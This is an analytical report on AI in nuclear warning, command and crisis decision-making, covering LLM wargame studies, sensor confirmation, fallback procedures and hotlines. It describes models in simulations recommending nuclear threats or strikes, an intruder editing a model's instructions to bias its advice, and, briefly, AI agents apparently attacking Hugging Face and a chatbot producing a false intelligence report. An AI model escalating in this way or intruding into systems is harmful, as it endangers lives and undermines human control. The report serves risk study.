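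Jensen and colleagues tested wording more systematically. Adding a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger, followed by one mentioning a strategic nuclear strike, raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about four for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect. The nuclear share averaged 31% across all models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines, which some of the models referred to, rather than prejudice. A separate study by Touchent, which the researchers cite, found that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

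An army that uses a model in a crisis will write its own instructions for it. The people who write them could unintentionally influence the model's advice, and an intruder who could edit the instructions might influence it deliberately.

### Invented stakes and missing choices

Players in a wargame know that nobody will die, but they can still take it seriously. Schneider and colleagues quote a survey comment from a player whose team had "overruled and impeached" them as head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons. A language model has even less at stake, since it faces no war, colleagues or election. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also notes that the world has only about 80 years of experience with nuclear weapons, so human restraint may be weaker than it looks.

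The rules of his game may also have encouraged the models to escalate. On each turn, the side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. The models could follow the score, and Claude once noted that its lead put it "close to total victory". Conceding usually meant losing territory under these rules, so the models' refusal to concede could be sensible play rather than a dangerous trait. Real leaders who use nuclear weapons would risk losing allies, cities and their own lives, which a territory score represents poorly.

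A different limitation of the benchmark is that its escalation scenarios offer one option for restraint and four for threats or force. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models then proposed combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, so the original list probably did not distort the scores badly.

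However, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledge, the benchmark has no option to request more information or to contact the other side privately. Requesting more information is the most important choice for questions about technical faults. The officers who handled the false alarms of 1980 asked other people what they could see and compared their screens with direct sensor data. The benchmark could not record whether a model would have asked for a second source.

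### Advising and commanding

Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and no government is known to have given them the role they have in his games. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, describes his work as more carefully qualified than most of the headlines about it, and objects to commentators who took it as proof that AI in military systems will inevitably create dangerous new routes to escalation.

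The benchmark is closer to how armed forces already use AI because it tests recommendations. Staff officers may still remove a nuclear threat from the list of options before a leader sees it, or the leader may reject it. But the recommendation could also make a threat that nobody had considered seem like a normal choice. Jensen and colleagues worry about this because their models recommended threats much more readily than nuclear use.

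We don't yet know how people would treat such advice in a nuclear crisis. In the aircraft-recognition experiments described earlier, people both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected a machine's advice, but they had seconds to answer and nothing to discuss. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for experimental wargames that put people and machines together under pressure, and asks governments to pay for them now. Such games would be far more informative than another contest between models, but slower and more expensive.

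### An experiment with a technical fault

None of these experiments varied the information that decision-makers received after a technical fault. Payne's simulated accidents changed what a state did but not what its leader knew. Players in the wargame learned of a weakness that nobody had yet exploited. A direct test would cause a technical fault during some games and compare the results with those of games without one.

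It would need two human teams on opposite sides and several moves. Partway through a crisis, one team would lose its link to its nuclear forces. Researchers would randomly assign each game to one of four versions:

- the link keeps working;
- the link fails without explanation;
- the link fails and an AI tool says that the cause is unknown;
- the link fails and an AI tool wrongly says that the enemy attacked it.

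The opposing team would not learn about the failure and would see only the first team's response, such as raising its alert level. Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of the fault, and comparing the last two would show the effect of a false explanation. The researchers could also record how long each team waited before acting, whether it looked for an independent source and whether it contacted the other side.

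Models could provide a cheap first trial. Payne has published his code and results, and chance decided which actions became accidents, so anyone could compare an opponent's next move after an accident with its next move after the same choice went as planned. That would help answer the question the quotations leave open. If about a tenth of the 268 nuclear-level actions he analysed went wrong, there are only about 27 cases to study, but running more games costs little. A researcher could also give one model a false report of a launch and see whether it requests confirmation. The results would suggest what to test with people, but couldn't replace those tests.

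The human experiment would be large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two versions, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. If a share $p_1$ of teams takes some action in one version and $p_2$ in the other, each version needs approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

teams that can suffer the fault, each with an opponent. In the first scenario of the cyber-nuclear wargame, 28% of the teams without an exploit went on nuclear alert. To detect a rise from 28% to 50%, each version would need about 73 games. To detect a rise in nuclear attacks from 5% to 15%, it would need about 137, which is more than all the teams in the original wargame. The researchers would therefore learn more from counting alerts, delegated launch orders and calls to the other side than from waiting for a team to start a nuclear war.

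## AI in nuclear warning and command

The players in the cyber-nuclear wargame defended a fictional command system with one known weakness. The real American NC3 system is far more complicated, and much of it is secret. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count over 250 components, which the armed forces have added piece by piece since the 1950s. The system must meet two conflicting demands. It must always let the president order a nuclear strike, even after an attack has destroyed much of the system, and it must never let anyone carry one out without that order.

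### From the first sensor to the submarines

Warning begins with a few satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then follow the missile through space. Software turns the data into a track and predicts where the missile will land. Officers at NORAD judge whether North America is under attack, while a different organisation, Strategic Command, directs the weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that this separation, which dates from the Cold War, reduces the risk that an alarm will lead automatically to a launch.

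The main command post is in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command has another near Omaha. If an enemy destroyed both, crews aboard specially equipped aircraft could still pass on the president's orders. To order the use of nuclear weapons, the president would prove his identity with a code and choose from a set of prepared plans. The Pentagon would then send a short encrypted order by several routes at once. Submarines can receive it without surfacing, because very-low-frequency radio waves penetrate seawater.

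With so many parallel routes, the equipment has few obvious single points of failure, although Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question how much of it would survive an attack. The clearest single point of failure is the president, who alone can authorise nuclear use. A false report that convinces the president misleads the whole system, even if the communications equipment works. The law provides a successor if the president dies, but that doesn't help if the president is alive and misinformed.

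### The time available

A president's decision time depends mostly on where the missiles are launched and how fast they fly. The first two estimates below come from Hays and the last from Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Shanahan is a retired American general who ran Project Maven in its early years.

| Scenario | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Missiles launched from another continent | 15 to 30 minutes |
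| Missiles from a nearby submarine, regional missiles or hypersonic weapons | A few minutes |
| A crisis in which nobody has launched | Days or weeks |

The president can use only part of a missile's flight time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites detect it after 2 minutes, radars confirm it 8 minutes later, and the forces need the last 5 minutes to receive an order and launch. That leaves 15 minutes for officers to confer and the president to decide. If a submarine near the coast fires a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, and radars confirm it 4 minutes after the satellites detect it instead of 8, only one minute remains.

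This deadline applies only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's missiles land. The United States doesn't say whether it would do that, respond after the first explosions, or wait until the attack was over. Hays writes that US plans include elements of all three and that the ambiguity is deliberate. The choice matters a great deal if the warning is false, because missiles, unlike bombers, can't be recalled after launch.

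### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

NORAD's false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led the Pentagon to issue guidance, quoted by Hays, that calls for two independent sources "using different physical principles", such as radar and infrared. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the American system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. Hays thinks a warning from the satellites alone might still be enough to wake the president, and no public document requires the president to then wait for the radars.

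Warning systems need different types of sensors because each type has its own weaknesses. In October 1960 the new radar at Thule registered the rising moon as a missile attack, but the moon would not have looked like a rocket flame to an infrared satellite. Sunlight on clouds, which Soviet satellites registered as missile launches in 1983, does not cause false alarms on radar.

Some invented numbers show how much the second sensor adds. Suppose that on a tense day the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000. Each sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 time in 1,000. Write $\pi$ for the prior chance of attack, $d$ for the chance of detecting one and $f$ for the chance of a false alarm. After one alarm, the chance that an attack is really happening is

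$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f} \approx 0.09$$

The alarm is probably false, because attacks are so much rarer than errors. If a second, independent sensor also gives an alarm, the chance becomes

$$\frac{\pi d^2}{\pi d^2+(1-\pi)f^2} \approx 0.99$$

Two independent sensors will both be wrong on the same day only about once in a million days, so their agreement is strong evidence.

Now suppose that one AI model interprets the data from both sensors and that, when there is no attack, it raises false alarms from both 1 time in 1,000. This probability replaces $f^2$ in the second formula, and the chance that an attack is real falls back to about 9%. The officer on duty still sees two alarms and may think the chance is 99%. Even if the model made this double error only 1 time in 100,000, the chance would be about 91%, so roughly one in eleven such warnings would be false.

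As with a silent satellite link, the officer's conclusion also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If fear has raised that estimate to 1 in 100, a single alarm implies about a 91% chance that an attack is under way.

No public evidence shows that a single model interprets both kinds of data today. But many proposals for AI in warning involve combining them, and the guidance on two physical principles does not specify how software should then handle the data. Hays says that software that combines the data must keep the evidence from each sensor separate. An air force could do this by using different models trained on different data, or by keeping a direct feed like those that exposed the false data in 1980.

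Even two fully independent sensors cannot give officers all the information they need to judge a threat. In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights, but Norway's advance notice had not reached the radar crews, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin his nuclear briefcase. Accounts differ on how dangerous the moment was. A second sensor would have confirmed the rocket's existence but not its purpose. Satellites and radars also cannot show whether an approaching missile carries a nuclear warhead.

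There may also be no second sensor to confirm a warning. The United States has closed two south-facing radars, in Texas and Georgia, and analysts cited by Hays worry about attacks from that direction. In 2021 China tested a weapon that could approach from the south by partly orbiting the Earth. Satellites should detect such a launch, but fewer radars could confirm it.

The Pentagon is improving coverage by adding large groups of cheaper satellites to its few expensive ones, so that an enemy can't blind it with a handful of shots. The older satellites were formally certified for nuclear use, but many of the new ones have not been. Hays asks how much weight a nuclear decision should give to the uncertified satellites' less reliable data, and the Pentagon has not answered publicly. An AI model might be used to weigh the data, and officers would then need to know how it had reached its answer.

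### What AI does now and what people propose

Specialists disagree on whether NC3 already uses AI. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarises a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, treats AI as already part of some NC3 components.

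Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. Computers have helped to recognise missile attacks since the early Cold War. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) counts this software as AI even when it follows fixed rules and human operators check its results. Shanahan seems to mean newer models, which learn from data and can behave in ways their designers did not expect.

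| Use | What public evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Recognising launches and calculating missile paths by fixed rules | In service for decades |
| Combining data from over 300 sensors for NORAD, with a tool called Pathfinder | In service by 2021 |
| Telling missiles apart from other objects with learning software | Experiments by the Missile Defense Agency |
| Helping officers to advise the president | An aim that Strategic Command stated in 2025, with few details |
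| Revising strike plans during a crisis | Proposals |
| Rerouting communications automatically | Research and proposals |
| Ordering a launch | No nuclear state has announced such a plan |

Pathfinder is the best-documented modern example. According to Mishra and Reiner, it lets NORAD's operators see together information that used to be in separate systems. They do not show that Pathfinder is part of the two-sensor check for a nuclear attack. They also write that software in nuclear command "often" analyses messages for signs of rising tension, but name no such system.

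Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that forces are already adding the most advanced AI to NC3, though they acknowledge that they inferred much of this. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with America's nuclear-weapons laboratories, but they describe that work as research and tests of what the models know, not the command of weapons. They also expect AI in a new Navy data link, although they acknowledge that its manufacturer does not mention any. They may turn out to be right, since General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command in 2025, called AI "central" to modernising the system. But Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the most critical parts of NC3.

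AI outside NC3 can also influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan worries that intelligence tools and chatbots could shape what leaders believe without their knowing it, as apparently happened with the false report on the Chinese ship. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. This seems a modest request, and would be easier to meet before a crisis than during one.

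### Russia, China and other nuclear states

The public knows even less about AI in Russian and Chinese nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues describe China's system as simpler than America's and less burdened with Cold War equipment, which would make modern software easier to add, but this is not evidence that China has added AI. The Pentagon's annual reports say that China is building satellites and radars so that it can launch before enemy missiles arrive. If so, China will depend more on correct warning than it did when it planned only to retaliate after an attack.

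Hays expects both countries to put increasingly sophisticated AI into their systems. His reasoning is plausible, but American planners could easily mistake his expectation for a fact and speed up their own programmes. Shanahan points out that merely believing that a rival has reduced human control could be destabilising.

India and Pakistan have smaller systems, with command centres close to their political capitals. Saltini and colleagues say this raises concerns about single points of failure. Missile flight times between the two countries are also very short, so if software misinterpreted a warning, people would have little time to correct the error.

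### Satellites with two jobs

Most parts of American NC3 support conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. This sharing, called entanglement, gives an enemy an ordinary military reason to attack equipment that a president would need in a nuclear war. One group of satellites was designed to carry orders during such a war, but Hays reports that conventional forces have been its main users. General John Hyten, a former head of Strategic Command, called the infrared satellites that watch for nuclear attack "big, fat, juicy targets". These satellites can also help defend a base against conventional missiles.

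The American political scientist Barry Posen described the underlying danger in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991). In a conventional war in Europe, he argued, NATO would have bombed Soviet radars and command posts and hunted Soviet submarines. NATO commanders might have wanted only to protect their aircraft and ships, but the attacks would also have weakened the Soviet Union's nuclear forces and its ability to detect an incoming strike. Moscow could have taken the attacks for the start of a campaign to disarm it.

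James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to satellites and cyber attacks in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Suppose that China disables American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past the defences of a base in the Pacific. Washington may think China is trying to blind it before a nuclear strike. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". A state could misread an intrusion into its warning network in the same way.

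He also describes a "damage-limitation window". A government might hope to survive a nuclear war by destroying some of the enemy's weapons on the ground and intercepting others. Both tasks need good information, so if its sensors fail one after another, the government may conclude that it has to act while enough of them still work, even if its own weapons are safe.

Official policies suggest that governments take attacks on nuclear warning and command systems seriously. In 2018 the United States said that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a severe non-nuclear attack on these systems. Russia's published doctrine also lists attacks that would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces among the possible reasons for using nuclear weapons. Such threats may deter an enemy from attacking warning satellites. If deterrence fails, however, the government has publicly committed itself to treating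 the loss of the satellites as nearly a nuclear matter.

Damage to a nuclear warning system does not always lead to rapid escalation. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones hit a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that helps warn of nuclear attack. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. It had other radars and knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons of its own, so the loss did not suggest that a nuclear strike was minutes away. An unexplained failure of several American satellites during a war with China would be much harder to interpret.

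AI could increase the risk of mistaking a loss of satellites for the start of a nuclear attack. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning model partly on simulations. If nearly every simulated attack began with the loss of satellites, the model might learn to treat that loss as strong evidence of an attack. Developers could reduce this risk by adding simulations in which satellites fail because of solar storms, software faults or a purely conventional war, but they would still be guessing how often each of these happens.

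Putting nuclear and conventional missions on separate satellites would make an attack on the nuclear ones easier to interpret and give an enemy in a conventional war less reason to strike them. It would also cost more and show an enemy who wanted to disarm the United States exactly which satellites to destroy. Separation is probably more practical for communications than for warning, because nuclear orders are short messages that a small, dedicated system can carry, while it is hard to imagine a warning satellite that could see only nuclear missiles.

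### From lost information to pressure to act

Although losing a satellite is not in itself a reason to launch, the usual argument is that leaders who lose information will fear they are about to lose the ability to retaliate, and that this fear will push them to use their weapons or let others do so.

A government's fear of being disarmed depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. American submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president who lost several satellites and even the land-based missiles could still retaliate. Shanahan and the Federation of American Scientists both warn that AI might change this by finding submarines and mobile launchers that are now hidden. A government that expected to lose these weapons might strike first.

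Finding most of the submarines would not be enough, however. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines. If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of sinking them all is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If an enemy had a 90% chance of destroying each of ten missile submarines, and each attempt were independent, at least one submarine would survive about two times in three. A single American missile submarine can carry up to 20 missiles. But the attempts might not be independent. If the enemy relied on one AI tracking method that worked on every submarine or on none, and it had a 90% chance of working, the chance of losing all ten would be 90%. A navy can guard against this by varying where and how its submarines hide. No public evidence suggests that any state can now track a whole fleet of submarines continuously.

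Countries with fewer hidden weapons have more reason to be afraid, but even their leaders have waited. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The wargame teams that had only a vulnerability also held back. But the 2022 incident involved a single missile on a calm day, and during a war Pakistani officers might have been less willing to believe it was an accident.

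A government that fears losing contact with its forces may delegate authority in advance, as some of the wargame's teams planned to do. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower allowed some senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. British prime ministers write letters of instruction to their submarine captains for use if an attack destroys the government. Hays has found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

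The risk that an officer with delegated authority will launch by mistake depends on what he must know before acting. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that let officers in a bunker launch a retaliatory strike. They could launch only if the leadership had activated the system, contact with the leadership had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions, so lost contact alone was not enough. Russian officers have since said that the system remains in service, but outsiders do not know whether it has the same safeguards.

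AI might shift authority without anybody deciding to delegate it. Hays warns that software that rearranges communications during an attack could leave out somebody who should take part in the decision. If the software failed to connect the defence secretary and two senior generals, the president would still have sole authority to launch, but would hear from fewer people who might object.

The last step, from pressure to an actual launch, has the least evidence. No government has ever used nuclear weapons because it had lost information. The Cold War alerts described earlier went no further than readying forces. The more likely danger is that one side's precautions frighten the other into taking precautions of its own.

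### How AI could reduce the danger

Better software could prevent some false alarms. In the earlier example, suppose separate AI models cut each sensor's false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and missed no more attacks than before. A single alarm would then imply about a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%, and two would leave very little doubt. The models would be most useful against familiar causes of error, such as sunlight on clouds. They could do less about an error that had never happened before, such as NORAD's faulty chip.

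Earlier confirmation would also give leaders longer to think. If AI reduced the radars' 8 minutes to 4 in the example of the 30-minute missile, the president would have 19 minutes instead of 15. Hays argues that clearer warning could allow longer conferences with more people. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that delay can help to calm a crisis because it leaves room for diplomacy. Both can be right, because time saved in detecting a missile is available for discussion unless officials use it to demand a faster decision. A model that recommends a strike in seconds saves time only on choosing a response, which people ought to do slowly.

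Finding faults is probably a safer use of AI. Many NC3 components are old, and monitoring software could alert technicians when a part is likely to fail. In a crisis, an officer who knew that a satellite's batteries had been weakening for three days before it went silent would have good reason to suspect a fault instead of an attack. Hays rates routine monitoring as low-risk, and the Federation of American Scientists lists maintenance among the uses to put first. The Federation also warns against "function creep", in which a tool approved for maintenance gradually comes to be used in decisions.

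Communications may benefit most from AI, which could notice that an enemy was jamming one route and move messages to another faster than a person could. Leaders who stay in touch with their forces have less reason to delegate authority or fear that they are losing control. But if the routing software controlled every route, a fault or intruder in it could cut them all, so it would need limits. Engineers could keep some radio links outside its control and give it a fixed list of people it must always try to connect.

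Leaders also have strong reasons to wait, with or without AI. Suppose that launching at once on a true warning saves the land-based missiles, and that launching on a false one starts a nuclear war. Write $L$ for the harm of losing those missiles by waiting and $W$ for the harm of a war started by mistake. Launching at once makes sense only if the chance that the attack is real exceeds

$$\frac{W}{W+L}$$

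If the mistaken war would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the missiles, a president should be more than 99.9% sure that an attack is real before launching. In the earlier example, even two independent alarms gave only 99%. These figures are also invented, and the comparison leaves out any lives that a quick strike might save by destroying enemy weapons not yet launched. But it shows why a president with submarines at sea can reasonably doubt a convincing warning. For a government that expected to lose all its weapons, $L$ would be much larger, and if the mistaken war seemed only ten times as bad as that loss, about 91% would be enough.

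In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching while under attack, since a surprise disarming strike on the United States was very unlikely. He kept the option, as have later administrations. A president can choose to wait only if the submarines will still be able to receive an order after the attack. Radios and aircraft that can survive an attack would therefore probably relieve more of the pressure to launch quickly than faster warning software would.

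## Fallback procedures, hotlines and rules on human control

Most protective measures work against only some faults. One that works well against lost contact may do nothing about false information or a captured system. For example, radios that survive an attack would help a president who has lost contact with the submarines, but after a false warning they would transmit an order based on the same mistake. The established military remedies deal mainly with lost contact, which is the easiest of these faults to notice and rehearse for.

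### Spare links and local computers

American units prepare for lost communications with a PACE plan, which names a primary, an alternate, a contingency and an emergency way to send each important kind of message. A brigade might start with a commercial satellite network, then switch to a military satellite. Its next option might be high-frequency radio, which can reach beyond the horizon by bouncing off the upper atmosphere, and its last a courier with a written order. Both the sending and receiving headquarters have to know when to switch, because they can't communicate if they move to different back-ups.

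Two satellite services that share a ground station may fail together, as may several AI suppliers that share a data centre. A courier is slow but depends on almost nothing that a satellite service needs.

The back-ups also carry much less data. An older high-frequency radio might send 2,400 bits a second. At that rate a 200-character message takes less than a second, a one-megabyte photograph takes almost an hour, and live video is impossible. A headquarters that relied on software to examine video would have to go back to short written reports. Somebody has to decide in advance what to drop first, so that the positions of friendly troops and orders to cease fire still get through. Otherwise, they may be stuck in a queue behind video.

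Computers in vehicles and drones can keep some AI working without a link, as the hubs in the US Army's new command network do. They can't run models as large as a data centre can, they use power that the crew needs for other equipment, and their data gets more out of date the longer the link is down. An enemy can also capture a vehicle with the model and maps inside it.

| Measure | Silence | Falsehood | Capture |
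|---|---|---|---|
| Several kinds of link | Strong, if the links fail separately | Almost no help, since every link can deliver the same false report | Helps if the intruder controls only some of the links |
| Computers in vehicles and drones | Keep local functions running | Little help, since local data may also be wrong | Limit remote control, but an enemy can seize the machine |
| Paper maps, voice orders and other manual methods | Keep a slow form of command | Help if people make their own observations | Strong, once staff know that they should switch |
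| Copies of data kept offline | Speed up recovery | Restore correct data if staff know when the error began | Strong, if the intruder never reached the copy |

### Knowing when to switch

A fallback succeeds only if staff notice the fault, the spare equipment works and staff can still operate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff notice an outage 99% of the time, and that the other two conditions each hold 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the fallback succeeds about 80% of the time. If the fault is instead a false report, which staff notice only 20% of the time, the fallback succeeds about 16% of the time. Spare equipment that never failed would raise this only to 18%.

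American weapons tests suggest that operators may not recognise a cyber attack. In 2018, GAO described a test in which a team simulated an attack by rebooting a weapon system, briefly leaving it unable to do its job. The operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. A subtle change to their data would presumably have been even harder to recognise.

A fallback mode can also cause an accident. In August 2017 the American destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had the steering system in a back-up manual mode, which let one control station take over the steering from another without the usual safeguards. Sailors moved the steering to a different station by mistake and then believed they had lost it, although the equipment still worked. The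 board blamed poor training and weak oversight by the Navy. An AI-assisted command system could produce similar confusion if some staff switched to manual control while others thought the software was still in control.

When an intruder has captured a network, defenders need a copy of its data that he could not reach. The shipping company Maersk nearly had none in June 2017, when destructive Russian malware spread from Ukraine through its computers. The journalist Andy Greenberg later reported that Maersk had about 150 servers that controlled who could log in, and that they copied their data to one another so that any of them could replace the rest. This protected Maersk well against the failure of a single server, but not against malware that could reach all of them. The malware erased every server except one in Ghana, which happened to be disconnected by a power cut. A military headquarters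 could deliberately keep a copy offline, though the data in that copy would be older.

### Keeping manual skills

Soldiers cannot use a fallback procedure they have forgotten. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a simulated Boeing 747 with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with the mental work that computers usually did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Staff officers who let software merge their reports may likewise remember how to use a radio but struggle to work out for themselves what is happening in a battle.

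There is early evidence of the same effect with AI. A study of Polish doctors in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool. The doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could explain part of the decline. But the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

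Loss of skill has its own dangers in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, warns that operators who depend on AI could panic if it fails. The workshop called for spending on people's skills as well as machines.

Restoring a lost skill is possible but slow. In the 2000s, the US Navy stopped training officers to navigate by the stars because satellite navigation made the skill seem unnecessary. It resumed the training some years later, partly because an enemy could interfere with satellites. An armed force that gave up manual planning would need instructors who still knew how to do it in order to restore the skill.

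Commanders have reason to avoid practicing fallback procedures. Practice takes time from other training, and a unit that fights an exercise with paper maps will probably be slower and look worse than one that uses every tool. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy gives them another reason, because exercises without meaningful use of AI face a funding review. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human skills and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress has not passed them, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

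Exercises that switch systems off prepare staff for outages. To prepare them for false reports as well, umpires would have to alter a few reports without warning and measure how long the staff took to notice. They would learn more if they also recorded who called an outside source. They would need to run these tests on separate equipment, since NORAD's false alarm of 1979 began when simulated data reached live screens.

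### The missile that landed in Pakistan

A fault that crosses a border needs a different remedy, because the other government has to decide whether it was a fault. On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's air-defence centre detected it at 6:43 p.m. while it was still over India, according to a Pakistani military statement in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022). The missile then turned toward Pakistan and crashed a few minutes later near the town of Mian Channu. Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) notes that it was unarmed and hit neither civilians nor a military target.

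India's explanation changed over the next two years. On 11 March its defence ministry blamed "a technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August the air force dismissed three officers, saying they had departed from standard procedures, Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's "combat connectors" had still been attached to a junction box, according to Ul Hassan's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan* (2024). The air force blamed the commander of a road convoy for failing to have the missiles disconnected before the launcher moved, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*.

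The connectors may not fully explain the launch, because Indian defence sources cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* said that a launch would also have required someone to bypass safety locks and enter launch codes. The missile apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it once it was in the air.

A hotline linked the two armies' directors of military operations, but Bloomberg reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that India had not used it. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on 10 March, and its government protested the same day. India first publicly admitted the launch a day later, about two days after it happened. Pakistani officials complained that India should have told them at once. Neither government has published a record of its calls, so Bloomberg's account is the best available evidence about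 the hotline.

Existing agreements did not clearly require India to notify Pakistan. In 2005 the two countries promised to notify each other before testing ballistic missiles, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile. In 2007 they promised immediate notice of accidents involving nuclear weapons, but this missile had no nuclear warhead. CASS, a Pakistani think tank, argued that India should use existing channels to report accidental launches quickly. It also wanted crews to remove real target coordinates from missiles during inspections and exercises, which would help even if a hotline call went unanswered. The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other for a similar reason, although crews can restore the targets quickly.

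An unused hotline can make an accident look more like an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government whose missile went off by mistake would call 90% of the time, while an attacker who wanted to gain time would make the same call 30% of the time. An officer who thinks an accident and an attack equally likely should raise his estimate of an accident to 75% if the call comes. If it doesn't, he should lower his estimate to 12.5%, because an attacker is much more likely to stay silent. A delay of a few minutes means little, since the other side may still be finding out what happened, but a delay of two days would be very hard to explain during a war.

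The circumstances of the launch probably did more to prevent escalation than anything the two governments said to each other. A deliberate attack seemed unlikely because there was only one missile, it was unarmed and hurt nobody, and the evening was otherwise quiet. Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared a similar missile to fire back but held off because something about the launch seemed wrong. If that is true, Pakistani officers judged the case correctly with no help from India. A government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. He was defending the dismissal of the Indian officers and had reason to stress the danger, but the launch could easily have led to such a situation if the missile had carried a warhead or hit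 a crowded village.

India should have called early to say only that it had launched one missile without a warhead and that no others were coming. It did not need to give a cause, which took months to establish. A government that waits to call until its engineers understand a fault in an AI system could take even longer.

### The planned US–China channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling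 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), does not mention the channel. There is no public evidence that the channel has begun to operate.

The US and Chinese governments have also not said publicly what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems. He said both countries would first need laws that make companies report such events, and then a shared threshold for passing the news on. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings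 Institution, a Washington think tank, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Limiting the channel to AI incidents is a practical problem because somebody has to know that AI was involved before deciding to call. OpenAI took a week to recognise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. American officers apparently learned that a chatbot was behind the false report on the Chinese ship only when they rechecked the intelligence. When a satellite link fails, operators also cannot tell the cause from the outage alone.

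A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem by listing events that officers could observe, so they did not have to work out the cause before reporting them. Each side promised to notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something interfered with those systems or their communications, whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. Washington and Beijing could use similar wording for the new channel and add unexplained intrusions into command networks to the list.

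A channel also needs someone willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. Leaders may refuse to talk because they are angry, or because they have not yet agreed on what to say. Triolo recommends a permanent staff of technicians, who could exchange basic facts while the politicians decide.

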